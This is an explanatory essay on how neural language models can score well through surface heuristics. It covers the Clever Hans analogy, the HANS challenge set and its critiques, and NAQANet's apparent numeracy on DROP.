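# Surface heuristics in neural models of numbers: the 2019 findings that models can be right for the wrong reasons

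## What it means for a model to be right for the wrong reasons

A model is right for the wrong reasons when it gets correct answers using a rule that does not perform the task. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut or a heuristic. It gives the right answer on most examples in a dataset, so a good score on that dataset may not reveal it. The usual comparison is with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

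Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, who had taught him to answer questions by tapping a hoof. By 1904 crowds were watching the horse add, count and read numerals. A commission of thirteen men looked for deliberate signals that September and found none. Hans also answered correctly for strangers when von Osten was away. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911) described the experiments that explained the horse's answers. In one, von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans gave the right total in 3 of 31 trials, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the sums knowing the answers. In another, Hans wore large blinders. He was right 89 percent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 percent when he could not.

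The cue was the questioner's posture. Hans started tapping when the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and stopped when the questioner raised his head with a tiny jerk at the correct count. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Once Pfungst knew the signal, he could get any answer he liked from Hans. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

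The horse's name also appears in HANS, a test set on which the shortcuts fail. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the test set, whose name stands for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. NLI is natural language inference, a reading task described below.

Pfungst needed different experiments for different conclusions. By watching the questioners he found a cue that carried the answer. The blinders and the fourteen taps showed that Hans followed it. The sums that nobody knew were the evidence that he could not add. Claims about models divide in the same way:

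- A shortcut can solve the dataset.
- A particular model uses that shortcut.
- The model lacks the ability that the dataset was meant to test.

These claims are distinct, though easily confused. A dataset may contain a shortcut that a given model never picks up, and a model may use a shortcut while also having some of the intended ability, much as a pupil who can add may still copy a neighbour's answer. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats "Clever Hans" behaviour as equivalent to using a shortcut, which leaves open whether the model could also do the task properly. Hans could not, so the comparison tends to imply that the model can't either.

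A language example from 2019 shows how much evidence the stronger claim needs. Niven and Kao studied a task in which a model must choose which of two unstated assumptions makes an argument hold. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 77 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Benjamin Heinzerling described their three checks in *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019). They counted words and found that single words such as "not" predicted the correct option better than chance. They gave the model the two options without the argument, and it still chose correctly 71 percent of the time. Then they rebuilt the dataset so that these words no longer helped predict the answer, and the score fell to chance. The word count only described the dataset, but the fall to chance suggested that BERT had no other working method for this task. Niven and Kao concluded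 that their own high score was meaningless.

That conclusion does not apply to everything BERT could do. In Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019), Sam Bowman, a computational linguist at New York University who had helped build a widely used set of nine language tests, agreed that the training data offered many shortcuts and that BERT could pick them up. He also thought that it had learned "something substantial about language", which is consistent with its using shortcuts, since a model can do so and still have some ability.

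### Why an ordinary test score cannot tell the difference

Developers usually score a model on an in-distribution test set, which is produced in the same way as the training set. Often they collect one large body of examples and set part of it aside at random. Such a test can expose a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut that works throughout the collection.

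Every question in a hypothetical dataset asks which of two whole numbers is larger. The dataset's writers unintentionally always paired numbers of different lengths. One model compares the values, while another picks the number with more digits.

| Question | Correct answer | Comparing values | Counting digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 52? | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 310 or 48? | 310 | 310 | 310 |
| 9 or 1,204? | 1,204 | 1,204 | 1,204 |
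| 31 or 2.75? | 31 | 31 | 2.75 |

The two rules give identical answers on the three whole-number questions and on any others written the same way. Both models score 100 percent, and adding more questions of this kind would not distinguish them. Their answers differ only on the decimal in the last row, and the in-distribution test has no decimals.

More generally, the gap between two rules' scores cannot exceed the share of test questions on which their answers differ. If *f* and *g* are the rules and *x* is a question drawn from the test distribution, then |accuracy(*f*) − accuracy(*g*)| ≤ P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)), because when the rules agree, both are right or both are wrong. A shortcut can therefore pass without being perfect. If one question in fifty paired numbers of equal length, and the digit-counting model guessed on those, its expected score would still be 99 percent.

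Training has the same problem. It adjusts a model to reduce its error on the training examples, and that error is no lower for the general rule than for a shortcut that is equally correct on those examples. McCoy and colleagues write that a model has "little incentive" to learn the harder generalisation when a heuristic often yields correct outputs. The rule the model learns then depends on other things, including its design.

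*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives an example from image recognition. A network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, and it could have used any of three features: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or the object's position, which correlated with its type in both the training and test images. People sort such pictures by shape. The network learned to use position, which could not be detected from its test score.

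Nothing in the data marks shape as the intended answer, either. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022) quotes a 2020 remark by Tal Linzen, one of the three researchers behind HANS, that models cannot identify what a dataset's designers intended and that they reproduce whatever statistical patterns they find. McCoy and colleagues proposed also testing models on examples that depart from the training distribution. But someone has to choose how those examples differ, usually with a particular shortcut in mind.

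### The two tasks

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by answering yes just because every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The second method would fail if the premise were "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply the hypothesis.

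The dataset, MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), has 392,702 sentence pairs for training, which crowd workers produced using text from several genres. Each pair is labeled entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction, or neutral. In many pairs, the sentences have few words in common. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reproduces one pair, labeled entailment, that matches "A member of my team will execute your orders with immense precision" with "One of our number will carry out your instructions minutely". These sentences share hardly any words, so a model that labels the pair correctly must be using something besides the rule about matching words, though it may not understand the sentences.

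BERT is a language model that Google introduced in October 2018. It first learns to fill in missing words across a very large body of text, then trains further on one task, a step called fine-tuning. In the NLI work, that task was MNLI.

The other dataset, *DROP* (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs; Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), concerns numbers directly. It contains 96,567 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, many of them summaries of American football games or passages of history. The questions typically require the reader to find several facts and then count, sort, compare, add or subtract. One paragraph reports that a painting sold for $16.3 million, above its high estimate of $12 million, and the reader must calculate the difference in dollars. The answer, 4,300,000, is not in the text. Another paragraph lists the field goals in a game, and the reader must work out which kicker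 made the most.

Dua and colleagues tried to keep out easy questions by running an existing question-answering system while crowd workers wrote and accepting only the questions it got wrong. This removes the shortcuts that system had learned, but a later, stronger model might still find others.

Scores on DROP use a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 100. It gives partial credit to a text answer that overlaps the correct one, and no credit when the number in the answer is wrong. People who knew the task well scored 96.4. Dua and colleagues released the dataset with NAQANet, a reading-comprehension model they had extended so that it could also count, and add or subtract numbers from the paragraph.

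### What the two papers of 2019 asked

R. Thomas McCoy and Tal Linzen, then at Johns Hopkins University, and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University asked whether models trained on MNLI had adopted three shortcuts based on the words and structure of the premise. They concluded only that the models' behaviour was "consistent with" the use of the shortcuts. In the terms set out above, this is a claim that particular models use a shortcut, and it depends on a further claim that the dataset rewards it. They thought BERT most likely had access to information about subjects and objects that MNLI had not taught it to apply, and they did not claim that it had no grasp of sentence structure.

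In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) investigated how NAQANet had done better than they expected on questions that depend on the size of numbers. Three of the five researchers had also worked on DROP. They defined numeracy as the ability to understand and work with numbers in digits or in words, such as recognizing that "23" is greater than "twenty-two". They looked for its source in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or piece of a word, although nobody had designed the standard embeddings to record that 23 is one more than 22.

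Neither paper is good evidence that neural models of numbers rely on surface shortcuts, though writers often cite the two together for that claim. The sentences in HANS are about doctors, actors, lawyers and judges, and none of them calls for arithmetic, so the paper contributes an analogy and a method to a discussion of numbers. Wallace and colleagues did study numbers, but their main conclusion counts against that claim. They found that all the widely used pre-trained embeddings they tested contained information about the size and order of numbers, to differing degrees of precision.

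The second paper is cited in this context because its models extrapolated poorly. Their performance held up on unseen numbers from inside the training range (interpolation) but fell, often steeply, on numbers outside it (extrapolation). This failure does not show whether a model has a limited ability or relies on a shortcut. A child who can add only up to a hundred is still adding, but a shortcut may also work on familiar numbers and break on unfamiliar ones.

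In an appendix, Wallace and colleagues describe something closer to a shortcut. NAQANet can answer a DROP subtraction question by using the surrounding words to assign a plus sign to one number and a minus sign to the other, without any information about how large either number is. They therefore left such questions out of their numeracy test. Better evidence of shortcuts in number tasks comes from other studies, published between 2019 and 2021.

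### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have gone beyond the in-distribution test in several ways, and the results do not all bear on the same question.

| Evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge set | Build examples on which a suspected shortcut gives wrong answers | Does the model answer as the shortcut would? |
| Perturbation test | Alter part of an example, such as its numbers, and compare the answers | Does the model still answer correctly after the change? |
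| Partial-input test | Remove or scramble something needed for the answer | How many answers stay right without it? |
| Probe | Train a small model to read a property, such as a number's value, from another model's embeddings or internal states | Is the information there? |
| Retraining | Add examples that contradict the shortcut and train again | Could the same model have learned better from other data? |
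| Looking inside | Trace the computation, and interfere with parts of it | By what steps does the model reach its answer? |

HANS is a challenge set. Niven and Kao used a partial-input test, in which they withheld the argument from the model. They called this probing, but Heinzerling objected to the term because a probe usually examines a model's internal representations, and their test examined its answers. The difference affects what one can conclude, because a probe can find information that the model never uses, while a partial-input test can expose a flaw in a dataset without establishing how a model behaves when given the full question.

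The hardest claim to support with any of these tests is that a model lacks an ability. A model can have an ability and still give wrong answers on a challenge set if its training data never required that ability, which is why McCoy and colleagues went on to retrain their models.

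## HANS, a test set on which the shortcuts fail

HANS contains 30,000 pairs of short English sentences. Every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but in half of the pairs the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. A model that accepts a hypothesis because its words match will get that half wrong, however well it scores on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues built the pairs around three versions of word matching, which they named the lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent heuristics.

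### The three heuristics

The lexical overlap heuristic is the assumption that a premise implies any hypothesis that uses only the premise's words, in any order. The subsequence heuristic applies only when those words also appear next to each other in the premise, in the same order. The constituent heuristic applies only when that run of words is also a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. All three heuristics often give the right answer.

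| Heuristic | A pair where it works | A pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors" |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" implies "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not imply "The lawyer danced" |
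| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" implies "The actor slept" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not imply "The actor slept" |

Each constituent case is also a subsequence case, and each subsequence case is also a lexical overlap case, because a clause is an unbroken run of words and any run of words in a sentence uses only that sentence's words. If *C*(*p*), *S*(*p*) and *L*(*p*) are the sets of hypotheses that the constituent, subsequence and lexical overlap heuristics accept for a premise *p*, then *C*(*p*) ⊆ *S*(*p*) ⊆ *L*(*p*). For example, "the lawyer danced" is a run of words in the sentence about the senator, but it is not a clause there, since "the lawyer" belongs with "near", so the subsequence and lexical overlap heuristics would accept it and the constituent heuristic would not.

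### Why MNLI might teach them

McCoy and colleagues expected models to learn these rules partly because most of the relevant pairs in MNLI support them. In its training set, they counted 2,158 pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it. Among these, 1,274 pairs support the narrower subsequence heuristic and 72 contradict it, and within that subset, 1,004 support the constituent heuristic and 58 contradict it. The lexical overlap heuristic is therefore right for 89 percent of the pairs it applies to, and the other two are each right for about 95 percent.

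The imbalance may come from the way crowd workers wrote the sentences. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that a worker who needs a sentence that follows from a given one can save effort by reusing its words. Because MNLI draws on several genres, McCoy and colleagues doubted that a single genre was responsible, and they conjectured that any NLI dataset collected this way would have the same bias.

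Even the 261 contradicting pairs are weaker evidence against the heuristic than they look. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could keep the heuristic and just answer "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in every 3,000 in the training set. One of them pairs "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

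The other reason was the design of the models. Some NLI models treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, which suits the lexical overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues thought that models that read the words in sequence might favour the subsequence heuristic, and that models that combine them according to a grammatical tree might favour the constituent heuristic.

However, the lexical overlap heuristic applies to only 2,419 pairs, counting both supporting and contradicting cases, or 0.6 percent of MNLI's training set. Digit counting, by contrast, could solve its whole dataset. McCoy and colleagues concluded that high scores on NLI test sets "may be due to the exploitation of invalid heuristics", but the three heuristics, as they defined them, apply to too few pairs to account for those scores. A looser rule, under which more overlap makes entailment more likely, could affect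 many more pairs, but HANS does not test it because the overlap in HANS is always complete.

### Building the test set

McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 10,000 per heuristic. One template for the subsequence heuristic pairs the premise "The N1 P the N2 V" with the hypothesis "The N2 V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. It produces, for example, the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran", which does not imply "The actor ran".

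HANS keeps its three groups of pairs separate even though the heuristics are nested. In the lexical overlap group, the hypothesis is never an unbroken run of words from the premise, and in the subsequence group it is never a constituent. Following only the constituent heuristic would therefore not cause a model to fail outside the constituent group. But a model that followed the lexical overlap heuristic would fail in all three groups, so we cannot tell from such a result whether it has also learned the narrower heuristics.

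HANS also controls for plausibility. If it had reversed "The student read the book", a model could have rejected "The book read the student" as absurd without using the premise. To prevent this, McCoy and colleagues started from a vocabulary in which every noun is a plausible subject for every verb, and they checked their additions to it by hand. This is why the sentences so often mention doctors, lawyers and senators.

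The other control concerns verbs that can take different kinds of object. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not imply "The doctor believed the lawyer". A model could hardly know this if, in its training data, the object of "believed" was always a person or thing and never a clause. For pairs like this, HANS uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each construction the pair requires.

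MNLI has three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral), but HANS uses just two, entailment and non-entailment, since it was often hard to say whether an invalid hypothesis contradicted its premise or was neutral. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. McCoy and colleagues took the label each model scored highest of the three and counted both contradiction and neutral as non-entailment. Merging those two labels before training gave similar results.

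### What the four models answered

They tested four models, all trained on MNLI:

- DA (Decomposable Attention) matches words in one sentence with words in the other and has no information about their order.
- ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) reads each sentence as a sequence, using a recurrent network, which processes words one after another.
- SPINN (Stack-augmented Parser-Interpreter Neural Network) combines words into phrases by following a grammatical tree that the researchers supply.
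- BERT, in its smaller "base" version, was the strongest of the four on MNLI, and the only one with pre-training.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | MNLI test set | Entailed: lexical overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
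| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Every model scored at least 93 percent when the correct answer was entailment. When the correct answer was non-entailment, nine of the twelve scores were below 10 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between two labels.

An overall score would have hidden this. Half of the pairs in HANS are entailed, so a model that always answers "entailment" gets 100 percent on that half and 0 percent on the other, and averages 50. More generally, a model that answers "entailment" with the same probability *q* whether or not the hypothesis follows has an expected accuracy of ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = ½. The overall score rises above 50 percent only if the model answers "entailment" more often on entailed pairs than on the others. BERT answered "entailment" on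 97 percent of entailed pairs and 88 percent of the others, which gives an overall score of about 55 percent. The other three models averaged 50 or 51.

The 50 percent baseline understates how poorly the models do on non-entailed pairs. *Generalization in NLI* points out that a model choosing at random among MNLI's three labels would be right on two thirds of these pairs, because two of the three labels count as non-entailment. BERT was right on 12 percent of them.

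DA ignores word order, so it represents "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" identically. Once it had learned to label identical sentences as entailment, it was bound to fail on lexical overlap. ESIM receives the words in order but scored no better. SPINN did slightly better than either on the subsequence and constituent pairs. Its tree-based input may have helped, because the hypotheses in the subsequence group cut across the phrases of the tree. BERT did best on lexical overlap, which McCoy and colleagues took as a sign that some of its success on MNLI came from using word order more than the other models did.

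### BERT's uneven failures

BERT averaged 16 percent on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, but its accuracy varied widely between templates. It was right 39 percent of the time on conjunctions, where "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not imply "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0 percent when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It scored 0 percent on non-entailed passives and 100 percent on entailed ones, so it predicted entailment regardless of who had done what to whom.

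On conjunctions whose hypotheses do follow, such as "The secretaries saw the actors" from a premise saying that they saw the scientists and the actors, BERT answered "entailment" 77 percent of the time, its lowest score on any entailed template. It gave the same answer for 61 percent of the invalid hypotheses. Some of its 39 percent accuracy on the invalid hypotheses therefore probably reflects a general tendency to answer "entailment" less often when there is a conjunction.

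A model that only checked for constituents would treat all subordinate clauses alike, but BERT did not. It always accepted "The banker ran" when the premise began "Because the banker ran", but it rejected the corresponding hypothesis about half the time when the premise began with a word such as "if" or "unless". It still did not handle conditionals correctly in general. Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it never rejected the conclusion that the lawyer danced.

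It also did worse on subsequence pairs than on constituent pairs, although the constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic. McCoy and colleagues suggested that the particular subsequence sentences may be harder, or that a model may adopt a general rule and learn exceptions to it.

### How people did

McCoy and colleagues also tested people on HANS to see whether its sentences were too hard. They divided HANS into 114 categories and gave workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, 20 examples from each. The workers averaged 76 percent, whereas workers from the same site averaged 92 percent on MNLI in another study. Three linguists who did not know about the project each judged one example per category and averaged 97 percent.

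HANS is therefore harder for ordinary readers than MNLI. Some of its sentences resemble ones that psychologists have used to mislead people. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some participants in an earlier experiment answered that Jerry had played the violin. But the workers labeled 75 percent of the entailed pairs correctly and 77 percent of the others. If they had been matching words, they would have done much better on the entailed pairs, as the models did.

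The workers' average of 76 percent is probably higher than the general population's would be, because the researchers discarded 105 of 200 participants for missing at least one simple control question. Discarding them probably affected the average more than the comparison between labels.

### Do the models actually use the heuristics?

McCoy and colleagues made a stronger claim in their abstract than when reporting their results. They took the models' low scores as "suggesting that they have indeed adopted these heuristics". Heinzerling, in The Gradient, presented the paper as an example of the Clever Hans effect.

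Pfungst varied the cue and saw the horse's answers change with it, but in HANS the cue is always present, because every hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise. The test shows that models usually answer "entailment" on such pairs, but it can't show that the overlap is the cause. The models don't simply answer "entailment" every time, since they would then fail on all of MNLI's contradiction and neutral pairs. But they could, for example, tend to answer "entailment" when sentences are short or unfamiliar.

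Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, argued that McCoy and colleagues had generalised from lopsided answers across a group of examples, and that this left open how far the model relied on overlap in any one case. They examined individual cases with influence functions, which estimate how much the model's confidence in an answer would change if a given training example carried more or less weight. If overlap drives an answer, the most influential training pairs should also have high overlap.

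They trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs and examined 30 pairs from HANS, one for each template. The most influential training pairs tended to have high overlap. They measured this tendency by fitting a quadratic curve relating influence to overlap. Its coefficient is larger when the high-overlap pairs are the influential ones, and it averaged 3.28 × 10⁻³ where BERT answered "entailment" and 3.30 × 10⁻³ where it did not. The same kind of training example seems to have shaped BERT's answers in both cases, so an answer of "non-entailment" does not mean that BERT ignored the overlap.

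On 50 ordinary MNLI pairs, the average coefficient was only 0.65 × 10⁻³. This fits the counts in the training data, since a heuristic about complete overlap should matter little where such overlap is rare. Han and colleagues warned that finding overlap among the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model exploited it. Training pairs that resemble a test pair may well have more influence on the model's prediction for it, whatever rule the model follows.

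Changing a cue gives stronger evidence that a model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava's *UNMASK* (2026) used a language model to propose surface features of MNLI's sentences, each written as a small program that detects the feature. They kept the features that correlated with a label and tested whether BERT over-predicted that label when the feature was present. A language model then rewrote examples to remove the feature while keeping the semantic relation between premise and hypothesis, and a different language model checked the rewrites. If BERT's probability for the associated label fell significantly, they concluded that BERT had exploited the feature.

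Nine of ten features passed for BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa, a model of nearly the same design with about ten times as much pre-training data. The procedure found the known biases involving overlap and negation, although the researchers had not specified them. It also showed that RoBERTa did not use some features that BERT did, even though both were fine-tuned on the same data. Neither correlation nor an ordinary test score would have revealed this difference. The evidence is causal in a way that the HANS scores are not. However, when several features occurred together, the rewriting removed them all at once, so a fall in probability may not be due to any single feature.

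Even so, BERT does not behave exactly like a model that uses only the overlap heuristic. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) describes a classifier that uses hand-picked overlap features and identified none of the non-entailed pairs in HANS. BERT identified some. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs varied from 5 to 55 percent between runs.

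Low-scoring and high-scoring copies of the same model also seem to have learned different strategies. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) took the five copies that scored best on lexical overlap and the five that scored worst, and gradually blended the internal settings of one copy into those of another. Blends of two low-scoring copies tended to keep working well, while blends of a low-scoring and a high-scoring copy tended to do worse than either copy alone. This result does not show what the strategies are.

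### Thirty templates and natural sentences

A second criticism is that HANS's thirty templates cover a small part of English grammar, and that a thousand sentences from one template may all test much the same thing.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, measured this by training BERT ten times with different random seeds. Let *Cᵢ* be 1 if a model gets example *i* right and 0 if it does not. The variance of accuracy over *N* examples is then

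Var(Acc) = (1/*N*²) Σᵢ Var(*Cᵢ*) + (2/*N*²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*).

If the examples were independent, their covariances would be zero, leaving only the sum of the individual variances. On MNLI's validation set, BERT's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points, compared with the 0.18 that independent variation alone would give. On HANS, the standard deviation was 1.51 points, compared with 0.10 from independent variation alone. BERT's answers to HANS examples were correlated in blocks that matched the templates.

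The variance of an average of independent results is inversely proportional to their number, so these figures make HANS, with its 30,000 examples, only about as stable as a test of 30,000 × (0.10/1.51)², or roughly 130, independent examples. Zhou and colleagues still considered such datasets good tools if researchers report several runs, and they recommended building more varied ones. The 2019 gap between labels is far too large to come from this instability alone, but a score of 0 percent on 1,000 subject-object swaps is better treated as a single finding.

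Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) argued in *Diversify Your Datasets* that a model may learn to pass one challenge set and still fail another that tests the same phenomenon with more complex sentences or different words. By the same reasoning, a model that fails on a few constructions won't necessarily fail on every sentence that depends on word order.

McCoy and colleagues partly addressed this in their original paper by also testing BERT on pairs from another research group. Those pairs had a different vocabulary and used comparisons, a construction absent from HANS. BERT was right on 100 percent of the entailed pairs, but on only 28 percent of the short non-entailed pairs and 26 percent of the long ones.

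Better evidence comes from sentences that people wrote. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on SNLI, an earlier crowdsourced NLI dataset. They sorted its sentence pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise.

| Share of words that overlap | Correct when entailed (%) | Correct when not entailed (%) |
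|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| 80 percent or more, but not all | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| Less than 20 percent, but not zero | 55.5 | 96.7 |

The first row reproduces the HANS result without templates. BERT failed in the same way on ordinary SNLI sentences, so the odd wording of HANS is unlikely to be the main cause of the failures, although both tests use complete overlap, which is rare in the training data. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) notes that training sentences often have 20 or 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) with only one or two in common, while HANS sentences are shorter and overlap almost completely. The paper offers this difference to explain the low scores of its own unusual model.

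The second row shows that a single unmatched word could raise BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 13 to 83 percent or so. Rajaee and colleagues concluded that HANS covers a smaller part of the problem than researchers had assumed. The unmatched word may reveal the answer, as when two men in the premise become two women in the hypothesis. Their finding is compatible with the lexical overlap heuristic as McCoy and colleagues defined it, which requires every word to match, but it counts against the common, looser summary that NLI models answer "entailment" whenever two sentences share many words.

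The last row shows the opposite error. When few words matched, BERT rejected almost half of the hypotheses that did follow. HANS has no such pairs, so a model could get a perfect score on it and still reject hypotheses because few words match.

### Whether MNLI gave the models a fair chance

In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argued that unless the training data are sufficient, nobody can tell whether a failure is due to the model or to a gap in the data that no model could overcome. They proposed a formal standard that breaks a task down into operations, such as negating a statement. The training data are fair if they show every operation acting on every kind of input it can receive. A simple learner that memorised those steps could then combine them to solve new cases.

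Geiger and colleagues applied the standard to their own artificial datasets, but natural text like MNLI's isn't guaranteed to meet it. Requiring verbs to occur 50 times in each construction addresses the concern only for knowledge about verbs. McCoy and colleagues largely accepted the point, since they attributed much of the failure to MNLI and found that the models improved greatly after training on pairs like those in HANS.

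Models trained on MNLI could still learn the right answers, however. SPINN's somewhat better scores suggested that the data contained some useful signal. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, trained several models on ordinary MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap part of HANS. The base version of BERT got 3.6 percent of the non-entailed pairs right after one pass through the data, while the large version of RoBERTa got 92.4 percent after six. RoBERTa's more extensive pre-training probably supplied some of what MNLI lacked, but it had seen no examples made to resemble HANS. The two models were only 5.5 points apart on MNLI's own validation set, which does not test for the heuristic.

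## Changing the numbers in the text: DROP and EQUATE

DROP and EQUATE, a set of NLI tests from the same year, both contain numbers, unlike HANS. Researchers used both to see what happens when only the numbers in a text change. Scores often fell, but why they fell depends on how the model had been finding its answers and whether the change affected the correct answer.

### How NAQANet produces an answer

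NAQANet treats a number like any other word. Its embedding for "53" concatenates two vectors, one from GloVe (a standard set of pre-trained word embeddings) and one computed from the word's characters by a small network. No part of the model was designed to represent a number's size or to compare two numbers.

The model can produce four types of answer:

- a run of words copied from the paragraph
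- a run of words copied from the question, as when the question offers two options
- a count from 0 to 9
- the result of adding and subtracting numbers from the paragraph

It first predicts which type the question needs and then gives its best answer of that type.

For the arithmetic type, a program extracts all the numbers in the paragraph, *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on. The model gives each number *nᵢ* a coefficient *sᵢ* of −1, 0 or 1, and ordinary code works out the sum:

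answer = Σᵢ *sᵢnᵢ*

Wallace and colleagues illustrate this with a paragraph stating that Super Bowl XXXI took place in 1997 and Super Bowl XXXVII in 2003. The question is how many years passed between the two games. The model can assign −1 to 1997, 1 to 2003 and 0 to any other number. The code then computes (−1 × 1997) + (1 × 2003) = 6.

To choose those coefficients, the model has to match each game with its year and work out from the word "after" which year to subtract, but it doesn't need to know that 2003 is larger than 1997. If the years were 1950 and 1990 instead, the same coefficients would produce the right answer, 40. The method is sound, like using a calculator, but getting the right answer this way isn't evidence of numeracy.

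One of NAQANet's errors looks like the result of choosing plus or minus signs without regard to the size of the numbers. Dua and colleagues report a paragraph in which a battle in 1683 marks the start of a 15-year war. Asked when the war ended, NAQANet answered 1668, which is before the war began, rather than 1698. It apparently subtracted 15 instead of adding it.

Dua and colleagues built NAQANet on a reading model called QANet, and much of its improvement over QANet came from the arithmetic branch, which can often work without numeracy. On the validation questions of DROP, a benchmark of numerical reasoning, QANet scored 30.4 F1, a version with the counting branch scored 33.9, a version with the arithmetic branch scored 45.7, and the complete NAQANet scored 49.2.

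NAQANet's training could also reward right answers reached by the wrong steps. DROP supplies the final answer to each training question but not the steps, so Dua and colleagues had a program find every way of reaching that answer, including any count or any pair of numbers with the right sum or difference. They then trained the model to make those routes more probable. If the answer is 4 because 26 − 22 = 4, a count of four would also be rewarded. They examined this problem in another kind of system, which translates questions into formal queries. In a sample of 60 questions, only 8 had a query that reached the right answer by steps matching the question's meaning. That figure does not apply to NAQANet.

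### What NAQANet could do with familiar numbers

Wallace and colleagues excluded addition, subtraction and counting questions because, in their view, these do not test numeracy. They then used word templates to select comparative questions, such as "Which country is a bigger exporter, Brazil or Uruguay?", and superlative questions, such as "How many yards was the shortest field goal?"

However, some of the questions they set aside do require numeracy. One DROP question is how much longer a kicker's longest field goal was than his second longest, when he had made kicks of 26, 22 and 19 yards. Choosing 26 − 22 requires putting the three numbers in order. Another is how many ethnic groups in Skopje had fewer than 10,000 people, which requires comparing each group's population with 10,000 before counting.

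| Validation questions | Number of questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9,536 | 49.2 |
| Comparative, either-or | 477 | 89.0 |
| Comparative, other | 227 | 49.8 |
| Superlative, all | 861 | 67.7 |
| Superlative, answer is a number | 475 | 69.2 |
| Superlative, answer is text | 380 | 66.3 |

NAQANet did far better on either-or comparisons and superlatives than on DROP as a whole. On the other comparative questions, such as which player had a touchdown longer than 20 yards, it did no better than its overall average.

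The superlative scores are hard to explain by a rule as simple as picking the largest or smallest number in the paragraph. One paragraph describes field goals of 33, 21, 53 and 24 yards and touchdown passes of 91 and 29 yards, along with a 1-yard touchdown run and an 80-yard punt return. NAQANet correctly gave the longest field goal as 53 yards and the shortest touchdown pass as 29. The largest and smallest numbers in the paragraph are 91 and 1, so a model following that rule would have got both questions wrong.

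The score of 89.0 on either-or questions is less reliable. Ran, Lin and colleagues (2019) found in *NumNet* that the first option is correct in many of DROP's comparison questions. Crowd workers had often made a new question by changing only the wrong option, so that "Germans or English?" became "Germans or Irish?", with "Germans" correct both times. A model could learn to prefer the first option without comparing anything. It is unclear how much this helped NAQANet, but guessing between two options already gives about 50 percent, and preferring the first would raise that.

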